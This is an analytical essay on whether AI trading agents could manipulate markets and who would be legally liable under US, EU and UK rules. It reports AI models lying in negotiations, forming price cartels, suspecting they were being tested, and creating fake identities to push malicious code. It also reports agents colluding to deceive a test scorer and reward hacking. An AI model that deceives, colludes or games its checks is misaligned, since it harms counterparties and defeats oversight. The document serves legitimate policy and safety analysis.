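Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for a discount without success. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

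This lie worked much like a spoofing order, because the supplier responded to a competing offer that did not exist. But such false claims are common in human haggling, and a model may treat them as a normal part of negotiation. Its training text is much more likely to describe spoofing as a crime.

Price-fixing is a better test of whether an agent respects the law. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. It later proposed similar arrangements anyway, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. It also paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six arena games.

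The models sometimes used price agreements to undercut their rivals. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which every model was buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could complain to a "management" address, but the reply was always that management might or might not act, and it never did. Brokers and exchanges can reject orders or close accounts, so these games may overstate how badly agents that trade securities would behave.

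One model's results don't reliably predict the next model's. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The later Opus 5 joined or proposed a cartel in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 did so in none. A broker that tested one version for misconduct would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

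Dishonesty did not reliably raise earnings, since the top earner never lied. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model avoided the deception of earlier Claude models and earned much less, but poor business sense alone could explain the low earnings. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty.

Some models also identify the business as simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected a test throughout the year and recalled details of the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a set price elasticity (how strongly demand responds to price). It also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged. This awareness could bias the results in either direction, because a model may lie more if it thinks no real person will suffer, or less if it thinks an examiner is watching.

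### Fake supporters for a piece of code

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of AI agents' hacking skill, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July, its staff noticed unusual data transfers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that they had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, attributed the fake identities to Anthropic's most advanced model. In October, AISI reported that the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful.

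A pump-and-dump carried out through posts requires much the same skills. The agent would open several accounts, write as different people and create the impression of independent support for a token instead of a piece of code. The incident shows that a current model can come up with this kind of deception to reach a goal, even though it can recognise the harm.

AISI's result is weaker evidence of how often a retail agent would do the same. AISI's agents were already working on an aggressive task with lowered safeguards, whereas a retail agent starts with an ordinary goal and its developer's usual protections. AISI's agents also had to persuade only one maintainer, while an agent running a pump-and-dump has to attract enough buyers to move the price and then sell before they lose interest.

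A large number of agents working together could make up for some of that difficulty. Faisal describes another incident in July, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Their developers had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

### How well the comparison holds for trading

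Profit is as definite a score as a test result, and breaking the law lowers it only when a fine or a blocked order reduces it. A language model fine-tuned on returns would also start with an advantage over an agent that learns only by trading, because its earlier training would already have covered spoofing.

But profit is a much noisier score than a coding test. The leap-year cheat passes every time, while the profit on a single trade mostly reflects price movements the agent did not cause. Training on live returns is therefore unlikely to teach a manipulation that earns only a few cents, such as the round trip in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model. Training is more dangerous in a simulator where manipulation is very profitable.

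Manipulation is also rarely the easiest way for a small account to profit, because it usually can't move a price far enough to cover its trading costs. An agent told to grow a portfolio can buy a broad fund and wait.

That changes if the customer demands a return of 5% a month (about 80% a year), which hardly any honest strategy can deliver reliably. The task then resembles a coding problem with no legitimate solution. Anthropic now tests its models for misconduct with a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, presumably because models are most likely to break the rules in that situation.

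Developers train models to refuse requests for manipulation, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused when Nandi and colleagues openly asked it for a spoofing schedule. But Opus 5's price-fixing and the fake identities in AISI's test both arose during longer tasks, from models that could recognise the problem. Refusal training probably makes planned manipulation less common, but it protects less well when the agent comes up with the idea itself.

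Tests are also easier to game than markets. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight types of recurring flaw in the tests developers use to compare agents. A coding agent can often read the test, try a cheat without penalty and see at once whether it worked. A spoofer has to predict how other traders will react, risks having its fake order filled and leaves a record at the exchange.

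Cheating is easier to confirm in programming tasks than in trading. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, whereas spoofing can't be confirmed with the same certainty from an exchange's records.

Some financial rewards resemble coding tests because they follow a fixed, published rule. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract used to pay out based on the price at a known moment, and some crypto projects hand out tokens for past trading volume. An agent could work out how to exploit either rule by reading it, without predicting how other traders would respond to a fake order. The evidence from reward hacking therefore gives more reason to worry about wash trading and last-second price pushes on crypto and prediction markets than about spoofing in a busy stock.

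## US law on manipulative intent, applied to an agent nobody told to manipulate

The main US manipulation offences require a guilty state of mind, known as scienter. Depending on the offence, this can be a particular purpose, an intention or recklessness. US law therefore distinguishes between fake buy orders placed by a person, a hand-written program and a self-taught agent, even though each costs other traders the same amount.

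The statutes apply to a "person", which in law means a human or an organisation such as a company. An AI agent is neither, so prosecutors and regulators must show that someone connected with the agent, such as its user or developer, had the required state of mind.

### Offences and the state of mind each requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Securities Exchange Act, which covers stocks and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now) and swaps (contracts whose payments depend on a price or another changing value).

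| Provision | Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act 4c(a)(5)(C), spoofing | Placing an order on a registered futures or swaps market | Intent to cancel the order before it fills |
| Commodity Exchange Act 4c(a)(5)(B), disorderly closing trades | Disrupting trading while a market sets its settlement price | Intent or recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud or manipulation involving futures, swaps or commodities | Intent or recklessness |
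| Exchange Act 9(a)(1), wash sales | Trading a security with no change of owner | Purpose of creating a misleading appearance of activity |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(1), matched orders | Entering an order to meet an opposite one of similar size, price and time | The same purpose, plus knowledge of the other order |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2), price manipulation | A series of trades that moves the price or creates activity | Purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
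| Exchange Act 9(a)(4), false statements | A buyer or seller making a false statement about a security | Purpose of getting others to trade, and at least reasonable grounds to believe the statement false |
| Exchange Act 10(b) and SEC Rule 10b-5 | Deception or manipulation in buying or selling securities | Intent or severe recklessness |

Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010, but only on futures and swaps markets registered with the CFTC. *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC's guidance on the ban, excludes reckless, negligent or accidental trading, as well as orders cancelled in good faith. But a single order can count as spoofing, and the CFTC refused traders' requests to require manipulative intent.

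That refusal could surprise developers. Suppose a developer tests an agent's cancel function by having it place real futures orders and immediately cancel them. The developer intends to cancel the orders before they fill but doesn't mean to fool anyone. The text of the ban seems to cover this test, but a court might not apply it so literally.

Recklessness is enough to violate the ban on disorderly trading in the closing period. The CFTC gives the example of a trader who builds up a large position just before the close with reckless disregard for orderly trading. The last-second Bitcoin trades around Polymarket's five-minute contract resemble this example. But the ban covers only trading on registered markets, so if an agent bought Bitcoin on an overseas exchange to win a bet, regulators would more likely use Rule 180.1.

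Under that rule, the CFTC doesn't have to prove that the price moved or that anyone lost money. When the CFTC adopted the rule in 2011, it defined recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes do not violate the rule.

Lawyers at Clifford Chance, an international law firm, argue that recklessness should not be enough to prove manipulation. Congress took the key words of the underlying statute from securities law, and the lawyers argue that the securities-law standard of intent therefore applies. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), where it described manipulation as intentional or willful conduct.

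The CFTC cited a 1998 ruling that allowed the SEC to proceed against a broker for reckless participation in a market manipulation. The broker had carried out trades for a stock promoter, so somebody else had intended the manipulation. When an agent manipulates a market without being told to, there may be no person who intended it.

The offences in section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act mostly depend on purpose, so it is unclear how they would apply to an agent that trades with itself to collect a reward for volume. The agent's user could argue that they wanted only the reward, although the reward depends on the trades looking genuine.

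Section 9(a)(4) could apply to a pump-and-dump that relies on false statements. A person selling a stock can violate it without knowing that a statement is false, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was and made it to get others to trade. If an agent invents and posts a takeover rumour that its user never sees, the user probably meets neither condition. Investors who traded at a manipulated price can sue to recover damages only from someone who willfully took part.

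Section 10(b), in the U.S. Code's *15 USC 78j*, is the broadest securities provision. The SEC applies it mainly through Rule 10b-5, whose text is in the eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. Negligence is not enough under Section 10(b) either. Federal appeals courts accept recklessness but define it differently. According to definitions quoted by the CFTC, the Seventh Circuit includes a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it, while the Ninth Circuit looks at the person's actual state of mind. The difference could matter for a user who never considered how an agent was making money.

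In a civil case, a regulator must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, while prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A breach of Rule 180.1 is a felony only if it is willful.

### How prosecutors proved what Michael Coscia intended

The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) is the closest precedent for spoofing by software. In 2011, Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write the two trading programs at issue.

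In one cycle, Coscia's software offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price and displayed large buy orders at three rising prices just below that offer. Once the five contracts sold, the software bid for five contracts one price step lower and displayed offers to sell 184. It bought the five and cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two thirds of a second and gained one price step on five contracts. Over about ten weeks, tens of thousands of such cycles earned Coscia $1.4 million.

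Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could trade against them. He also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing concrete distinguished his intent from theirs. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, and part of their evidence was statistical.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders or trading overall | Comparison |
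|---|---|---|
| Share of orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Park explained these numbers when he told the jury that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled a large order after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), when part of it filled, or when the small order on the other side had filled completely. The small orders had no such protection against being filled. When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia why, he said this was "just how it was programmed".

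The court contrasted Coscia's orders with legal ones that a trader cancels only because of something that happens later. Coscia's cancellations also followed later events, but his conditions for cancelling covered almost everything that could happen to a large order, including the mere passage of time. The judges concluded that he had always intended to cancel and upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence. They added that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing.

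In *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), former JPMorgan traders Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak relied on the distinction between planned and conditional cancellation. They argued that they had intended to cancel their large orders only if the order on the other side filled. The Seventh Circuit upheld their convictions. They had placed their orders by hand, so there was no program design to examine, but former co-workers testified about their behaviour. One said that Smith grew angry and threw his glasses at the screen when somebody filled a deceptive order.

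### If the program had found the tactic itself

Suppose Coscia had instead asked Park for a learning trader, rewarded it for making a profit and let it trade. Coscia told the CFTC that he got his idea by watching the screen and noticing that more trades happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. A learning trader can discover that pattern without any person noticing it, much as Byrd's simulated learner learned to exploit traders who followed the order book.

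Park could then have testified only that his client wanted to make money, and the jury would have heard nothing about decoys. Park would not have written the three cancellation rules. The program might still have canceled its large orders at the same moments, but only because training had given that action the highest estimated reward, and Coscia could truthfully have said that he never asked for it.

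The same statistics would be weaker evidence of intent against the owner of a self-taught program. Coscia had specified how his programs should behave, so their trading records helped to show what he wanted. A self-taught program's records show what it does, but its owner may not have known it would do that when switching it on.

The program's training could still provide evidence about the intent of the people behind it. Before training his learner, Byrd checked that a hand-written spoofing rule was profitable in the same simulator. That was sensible in a research project, but a trading firm that did the same and then used the resulting program on a real exchange would have difficulty claiming that the program's spoofing surprised it.

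A language-model agent might leave a written plan, such as a note that it will display a large bid to attract buyers and withdraw the bid after selling. The note would be as explicit as Park's testimony, but the plan would be the agent's, and the user might never have read it. If a human employee had written the note, a court could often attribute the employee's intent to the employer. It is an open question whether a court would do the same with text from a program, which is not a legal person.

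The gap also affects fraud charges. In Smith's case, the Seventh Circuit treated spoofing as an implied false statement, because other traders think the spoofer intends to trade when the spoofer intends to cancel. If no person intended to cancel, it's hard to identify anyone who made the false statement.

### Real trades made for a bad purpose

Coscia placed orders that he meant to cancel. Completed trades are harder to call deceptive, because the buyer pays for the asset and takes on the risk of owning it. The exchange's records may look the same whether the buyer wanted to own the asset or to push up its price.

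The hedge fund manager Neil Phillips wanted the dollar-rand exchange rate to move, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025). His fund had paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before the option expired. Early on 26 December 2017, when few people were trading, Phillips told a banker that he aimed to "trade thru" that level. On his instructions, the banker sold $725 million for rand in less than an hour. Phillips told him to stop as soon as the rate reached 12.499.

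The judge at Phillips's trial told jurors to ask whether he would have made the same trades, at the same times and in the same amounts, without an intent to deceive. If so, the trades were not manipulative, even if he also had a bad motive. To find manipulation, jurors also had to find that he made the trades in order to affect the exchange rate, not just that he knew they would. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud.

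On appeal, Phillips argued that he could be guilty only if deception was his sole intent. He claimed he had also bought rand to keep profiting from its rise after the option paid out. The Second Circuit replied that a person with several reasons for acting can still be guilty if one of them is an intent to deceive. *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined without comment in June to hear the case. Its refusal leaves the conviction in place but is not a ruling that the Second Circuit was right.

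Other courts have disagreed about whether a trader's purpose alone can make trading manipulative. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's view that it can, and upheld penalties against brokers who had supported a stock's price with real bids and purchases. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the Third Circuit held that short sales (sales of borrowed shares) were not manipulative without some further deception. The Second Circuit has also said that heavy short selling is not manipulative by itself, but it treats fraudulent intent as the additional element required.

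The judge's test in Phillips's trial is easy to apply to a trading agent but much harder to apply to its user. An agent might hold a bet on Bitcoin's price and buy Bitcoin ten seconds before the bet settles. If it would not have bought without the bet, its purchase looks like Phillips's. But the user may have only asked the agent to grow the account and never known about the purchase. In that case, the user did not intend to move the price, and the agent was not bound by any legal duty.

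Users might also argue that a market's own rules allowed what their agent did. Avraham Eisenberg made this argument after he drove up the price of a crypto token called MNGO in 2022 and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings from the trading platform Mango Markets. A judge overturned his convictions in May 2025, two of them because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district.

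However, the judge did not accept this defence for all of Eisenberg's conduct. According to Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025), what Mango's software permitted was irrelevant to whether Eisenberg had lawfully traded the token on other platforms. An agent that trades on one market to exploit another market's published settlement rule would face the same difficulty.

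### When an agent trades with itself

Accidental self-trades, like those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Nandi and colleagues' simulated market, are not wash sales under section 9(a)(1), because nobody made the trades to create a misleading appearance of activity.

Unintentional self-trades can still create a legal duty for a brokerage firm. Rule 5210 of FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, requires firms to publish only genuine trades and quotes. A supplement to the rule generally treats unintentional self-trades as genuine, but it requires firms to have procedures reasonably designed to find and prevent a pattern of them from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. Self-trades between unrelated algorithms at the same firm are generally acceptable.

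One forgotten sell order would therefore cause little trouble, but an agent that regularly trades with itself might well produce the kind of pattern that firms have to prevent. A firm could breach this duty even if neither its staff nor the customer intended any self-trading.

FINRA introduced the supplement before customers could connect their own AI agents, and it is unclear how the wording applies to those agents. Suppose a customer runs two agents on the same model, and one sells to the other. The customer might describe them as separate strategies, while FINRA might consider them related algorithms. If the agents belong to different customers, the shares change owners, so the trade is not a self-trade.

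Futures have their own wash-sale ban in the Commodity Exchange Act. The Seventh Circuit noted in Coscia's case that the Act defines spoofing but not wash sales.

### The same cancelled orders in four situations

A hypothetical agent trades Bitcoin futures on a registered US exchange. Over three weeks, it places 500 offers to sell two contracts each. With each offer, it also displays a bid for 40 contracts and withdraws it within seconds. Other traders accept 300 of the small offers and fill only one of the large bids.

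The exchange's records are the same in each of the four situations below. The last column assumes the agent placed similar orders for a stock, which the futures spoofing ban does not cover.

| Situation | Spoofing ban | Rule 180.1 | Similar orders for a stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the orders | Covers the user | Covers the user | Rule 10b-5 and probably section 9(a)(2) |
| The user saw alerts and carried on | Possible if carrying on shows intent | Likely, as recklessness | Rule 10b-5 possible, section 9(a)(2) less likely |
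| The developer had test results showing the risk | Unlikely | Unsettled | Rule 10b-5 unsettled |
| Nobody knew | No violation | No violation unless the ignorance was itself reckless | The same |

#### The user asked for the orders

If the user told the agent to show large bids and withdraw them before anyone could fill them, the case closely resembles Coscia's. The user's message would serve as evidence of intent, as Park's testimony did. It wouldn't matter that the user never wrote the word "spoofing" or that the agent chose the sizes and prices.

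A user who didn't know that spoofing was illegal could still be convicted. Christopher Jordan, a third trader in the Smith case, told an FBI agent that he hadn't thought he was doing anything wrong. At his wire fraud trial, the judge instructed the jury that it could find he had acted knowingly even if he didn't know he was breaking federal law. Ignorance might help a defendant more under Rule 180.1, because the judge in Phillips's trial under that rule defined acting willfully as having a purpose to disobey or disregard the law.

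For a stock, the SEC could rely on Rule 10b-5 and section 9(a)(2), as it did against the trading firm Avalon, which a jury found liable in 2019 for layering. Section 9(a)(2) requires a series of transactions, and only the small sales were transactions, since the cancelled bids never traded.

A vaguer instruction would make the outcome less certain. "Get buyers to come up to your price" could mean spoofing or just waiting for higher bids, and a jury would have to decide which the user meant.

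#### The user saw alerts and carried on

Suppose the user asked only for profit, but after a week the broker warned that the agent's orders looked like spoofing. The user saw that the account was growing and dismissed the warning. A regulator would have a strong argument under Rule 180.1 that the user was reckless about the orders placed after that.

Prosecutors could also rely on "conscious avoidance", a doctrine that lets a jury treat defendants as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. *2nd Circ. Backs $58M IcomTech Ponzi Convictions, Sentences* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Second Circuit approved such a jury instruction in a crypto fraud case because there had been enough red flags.

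Knowledge may not be enough to violate the spoofing ban, though, because the ban requires an intent to cancel. A prosecutor could argue that a user who understands what the large bids are for, and keeps the agent running to profit from them, has adopted the agent's plan. The user could answer that expecting an agent to cancel an order is different from intending it. The courts in the Coscia, Smith and Phillips cases did not have to decide this, because those defendants chose their own tactics.

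Much would depend on what the alert contained. Robinhood's trade notices, for example, would show the 300 small sales and the one large purchase but might not show the 499 canceled bids. A user who received only those notices might reasonably believe the agent was trading normally.

#### The developer had test results showing the risk

In this version, the user knows nothing, but the developer's tests before release showed the agent placing such orders in 2% of simulated sessions. The developer released it anyway without a warning.

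The spoofing ban is a poor fit because the developer neither wanted nor placed the orders. Rule 180.1 covers a person who recklessly uses a manipulative device, "directly or indirectly", but releasing software that might manipulate a market may not count as using such a device. Even if it does, a court would have to decide whether the release was reckless. A developer that found the problem, retrained the agent and saw the rate of manipulation fall to almost zero would be in a far better position than one that ignored the problem.

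A company's safety team might know about the tests while the executives who approve the release do not. The CFTC noted in 2011 that appeals courts disagreed about whether one employee's conduct can be combined with another's state of mind to hold a company liable for fraud. The disagreement came from private securities lawsuits, and the CFTC knew of no ruling on the point in a government securities fraud case.

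Prosecutors might try to charge the developer with helping the user to spoof, but this generally requires that the user committed an offence, and it is difficult to prove even then. In 2019, prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had written custom software for the convicted spoofer Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them. A developer who sells the same agent to everyone, rather than building it for a particular spoofer, would be even harder to convict.

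#### Nobody knew

If no one asked for the orders, saw a warning or had test results, none of the offences in the first table seems to apply. The CFTC stated that Rule 180.1 does not cover negligence or inadvertent mistakes, and the spoofing ban has a stricter intent standard. Misled traders would have no claim under section 9 either, because nobody willfully took part. EU and UK rules that consider an order's effect might still apply to similar conduct there.

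A regulator's best argument would be that the firm's ignorance was itself reckless, for example because it let an untested agent trade large sums and never looked at its orders. In 2011, a trade association of fuel sellers urged the CFTC to use the recklessness standard to demand more diligence from people who use automated trading. The CFTC adopted the standard but said it was not imposing any new duty of inquiry or diligence. Regulators would therefore have to show that the danger was obvious, not just that someone failed to look for it.

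Whether the risk of manipulation was obvious will depend partly on published research. A trading firm that trains a program on profit alone, in a simulator where other traders react to displayed orders, can now read about experiments in which such programs learned deceptive tactics. A retail customer who connects a well-known AI assistant and asks it to grow $1,700 has much less reason to expect spoofing, because no published test has yet shown a language-model agent doing it unprompted during ordinary trading.

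## Rules that look at effect, and who answers for the agent

When nobody connected with an agent wanted or expected it to mislead other traders, US regulators have few rules they can enforce. European and British regulators can act if the agent's orders misled the market or were likely to, whatever anyone intended. They still have to find a person to hold responsible, but the agent's conduct may depend on its user, the maker of its model, the builder of its trading software and the broker.

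### Misleading signals without proof of intent

The main European rule is Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014). Under it, a person manipulates a market by placing an order, making a trade or doing anything else that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. Fixing a price at an artificial level also counts. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the person meant to mislead anyone or that any trader was misled.

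One of the examples the article then gives covers placing, changing or cancelling orders on a trading venue, and expressly includes algorithmic strategies. These orders are manipulation if they mislead the market by disrupting the trading system, by making genuine orders harder to identify or by creating a false signal. The example applies to "any available means of trading", so it covers an agent that sends one order a minute as well as a high-frequency program.

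For false statements, the person who spread them must have known, or ought to have known, that they were false, so carelessness is enough. Another example doesn't require a false statement. It covers someone who buys an asset, publishes an opinion about it and profits from the effect on the price without properly disclosing the holding. An agent with a social media account could easily do this by accident. It might buy shares in a small company, post its view that they are cheap without disclosing that it holds them, and sell after the price rises.

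A trader whose orders gave a misleading signal can escape liability by showing both that the trader had legitimate reasons and that the orders conformed with an accepted market practice. National regulators have formally accepted very few practices, mostly contracts under which a broker trades a company's shares to keep them liquid. Read literally, the defence is therefore unavailable to almost all ordinary traders, even innocent ones.

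The rule therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "false or misleading". The accidental agent in the first section bid for 1,000 shares and cancelled after reading a worrying headline. It would have bought the shares while the bid was open, so the bid gave a true signal and the agent's owner needs no defence. A spoofer's bid looks the same on the screen but is misleading because the spoofer doesn't want it filled. Purpose still matters under this rule, but a regulator can infer it from the pattern of orders, without proving what any person was thinking.

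An annex to the European Union's rules lists warning signs of manipulation, including orders that change the visible order book and are withdrawn before they trade. Regulators and firms must consider these signs, but the rules do not treat them as proof in themselves.

The Market Abuse Regulation covers instruments such as shares, bonds and futures. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied a similar effect-based rule to crypto tokens since the end of 2024. The defence under the crypto rule is easier to meet, since it requires only legitimate reasons. This rule may matter more for retail agents, because their accounts are too small to move most other prices.

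### Criminal penalties and the British rules

A separate EU law, Directive 2014/57/EU, requires member states to make market manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. The maximum prison sentence must be at least four years. A customer who knew nothing of an agent's spoofing would not meet the intent requirement, but could still be fined under the Market Abuse Regulation. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €5 million for individuals and €15 million for companies.

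The UK kept its own copy of the European Union regulation when it left and now amends it separately. British law had already moved away from requiring intent. The regulator had fined Winterflood, a market maker, £4 million for its part in a scheme to push up a share price. Winterflood argued that market abuse required a purpose of misleading people, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2010.

A later case is closer to what an agent might do. In 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, fined the former bond trader Paul Walter £60,090. Walter had posted bids, and when other traders' algorithms raised theirs in response, he sold to them and cancelled his own. The FCA treated this as negligence, not deliberate abuse, because an experienced trader should have recognised the problem.

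British criminal law has a stricter intent requirement. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, a person who creates a misleading impression of a market commits a crime only if they intended to create that impression. They can be guilty even if they were only reckless about whether it was false. The offence carries up to ten years in prison.

### The same cancelled bids on a European exchange

Suppose the agent from the previous section's example had traded futures on an EU exchange and again withdrawn 499 of its 500 large bids within seconds. It would have displayed demand for 20,000 contracts in total and bought 40.

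News could explain one quickly withdrawn bid, but it is very hard to explain 499 of them that way, each alongside a small offer to sell. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the bids gave a false picture of demand, without reading the agent's notes or finding out how it learned the tactic. The customer's knowledge would mainly affect the penalty.

| What the customer knew | Market Abuse Regulation, EU or UK version | Criminal law |
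|---|---|---|
| Asked for the orders | Manipulation | A crime in the UK, and in the EU at least in serious cases |
| Saw alerts and carried on | Manipulation, probably with a larger fine than for ignorance | Possible if carrying on shows intent |
| Knew nothing | Probably manipulation | No crime by the customer |

The last row is marked "probably" because the effect test doesn't settle who placed the orders. Article 12 applies to a person who places an order, so a regulator would have to treat the customer as having placed orders that the customer never saw.

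### The customer

The law often treats a human agent's acts as the acts of the person they represent. An employer can be liable for what an employee does on the job, even if the employer forbade it. The US Commodity Exchange Act has a similar rule for anyone who acts for another person within the scope of their employment or office.

These rules assume that the agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, instead treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the program's orders belong to the customer, as if the customer had typed them in, but the program has no intentions to attribute to the customer. Attributing the orders is enough for a rule about effects, but it doesn't close the gap in US law, because the spoofing ban also requires someone who intended to cancel.

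Courts have sometimes looked to the programmer for the missing state of mind. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's highest court, involved a program that sold the cryptocurrency Ether at about 250 times its market price after another company's system failed. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were void for a mistake the seller knew about. The court judged the seller's knowledge by what the seller's programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

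This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. If a trading agent learns a tactic in training, or a language model generates one while trading, no programmer wrote it, so asking what the programmer knew may reveal nothing.

Robinhood's terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Customers must review their account activity, make sure the agent works as intended and accept all risk for its orders.

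These terms can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, but they don't bind regulators or any trader the agent misled. They could also count against the customer, because someone who agreed to watch an agent and then never looked at its orders will find it harder to claim they were careful.

The customer may be the person least able to prevent the manipulation. A retail customer can switch the agent off, but usually can't retrain the model, test it in a simulated market or tell whether a series of cancelled bids is suspicious.

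### The model's maker and the tool's builder

The company that made the underlying model is much harder to hold responsible, because it didn't place the orders and may not know that a customer is using its model to trade. In a letter to the SEC, two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives and five colleagues wrote that AI firms had so far operated largely outside securities regulation (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

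Product liability law doesn't fill the gap. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as those from buying shares at a manipulated price. The European Commission also proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

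One practical argument for holding the model's maker responsible is that it can correct bad behavior for every customer at once. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Opus 5. But the maker can't see an agent's open orders at a broker, and it doesn't control what the customer asks for. It would be hard to blame the maker alone if a customer demanded a return of 5% a month and ignored every warning.

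Some customers use a trading tool that combines a model with instructions, notes and access to a brokerage account, built by a company other than the model maker. That company is in a weaker legal position than the model maker because it knows the agent will trade, chooses which actions the agent can take, and may fine-tune the model to maximize profit. If it did that fine-tuning in a simulator where other traders react to displayed orders, it would recreate the conditions in which Byrd's learning agent learned to spoof.

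The tool's builder might also need to register as an investment adviser, and would then owe its customers legal duties. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC when an agent or its developer would have to register. But those duties mainly protect the adviser's clients, and a client makes money when its agent spoofs successfully. Registration would help the traders misled by the spoofing only if it also gave regulators a way to inspect the tool and require controls.

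Often there is no separate builder, because the customer connects an assistant such as Claude directly to the broker. In other cases the broker is the builder. Robinhood, for example, has offered agents inside its own app since September. A broker that designs an agent's interface and selects the available models can't as easily describe the agent as someone else's tool.

### The broker

US brokers have to supervise their own business, including the orders they accept, and they can't avoid this duty through a customer agreement. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or with FINRA's rules. Robinhood can decline to audit an outside company's model, but it still has to look for manipulation in the orders it receives.

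In the EU, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that execute trades to have systems for detecting and reporting suspicious orders. The broker can notice 499 withdrawn bids without access to the agent's reasoning. If it misses them because its surveillance is poor, it has broken its own duty, whether or not anyone is liable for the manipulation.

But a broker sees only part of what an agent does. If the agent bets on Polymarket and then buys Bitcoin through Coinbase to influence the result, Coinbase sees a purchase with nothing obviously wrong.

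FINRA has warned about AI agents but hasn't settled how these duties apply to one that a customer brings from outside. Its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025) has a new section on generative AI, which Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes as FINRA's first discussion of the risks of AI agents. FINRA warned that badly designed reward functions could lead an agent to make decisions that harm "investors, firms, or markets". That warning fits a reward based only on profit well.

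FINRA's guidance is mainly about agents that brokerage firms use themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), companies considering such agents should ask whether the agents' autonomy creates new supervisory obligations and adopt controls designed for the agents. FINRA published the guidance more than five months before Robinhood let customers connect their own agents.

In their letter of 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its obligations. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on order sizes, approval procedures or transaction logs, and whether agents with similar training could contribute to market manipulation by acting alike. Most of their 13 questions are about protecting the agents' users, and only two mention manipulation by name.

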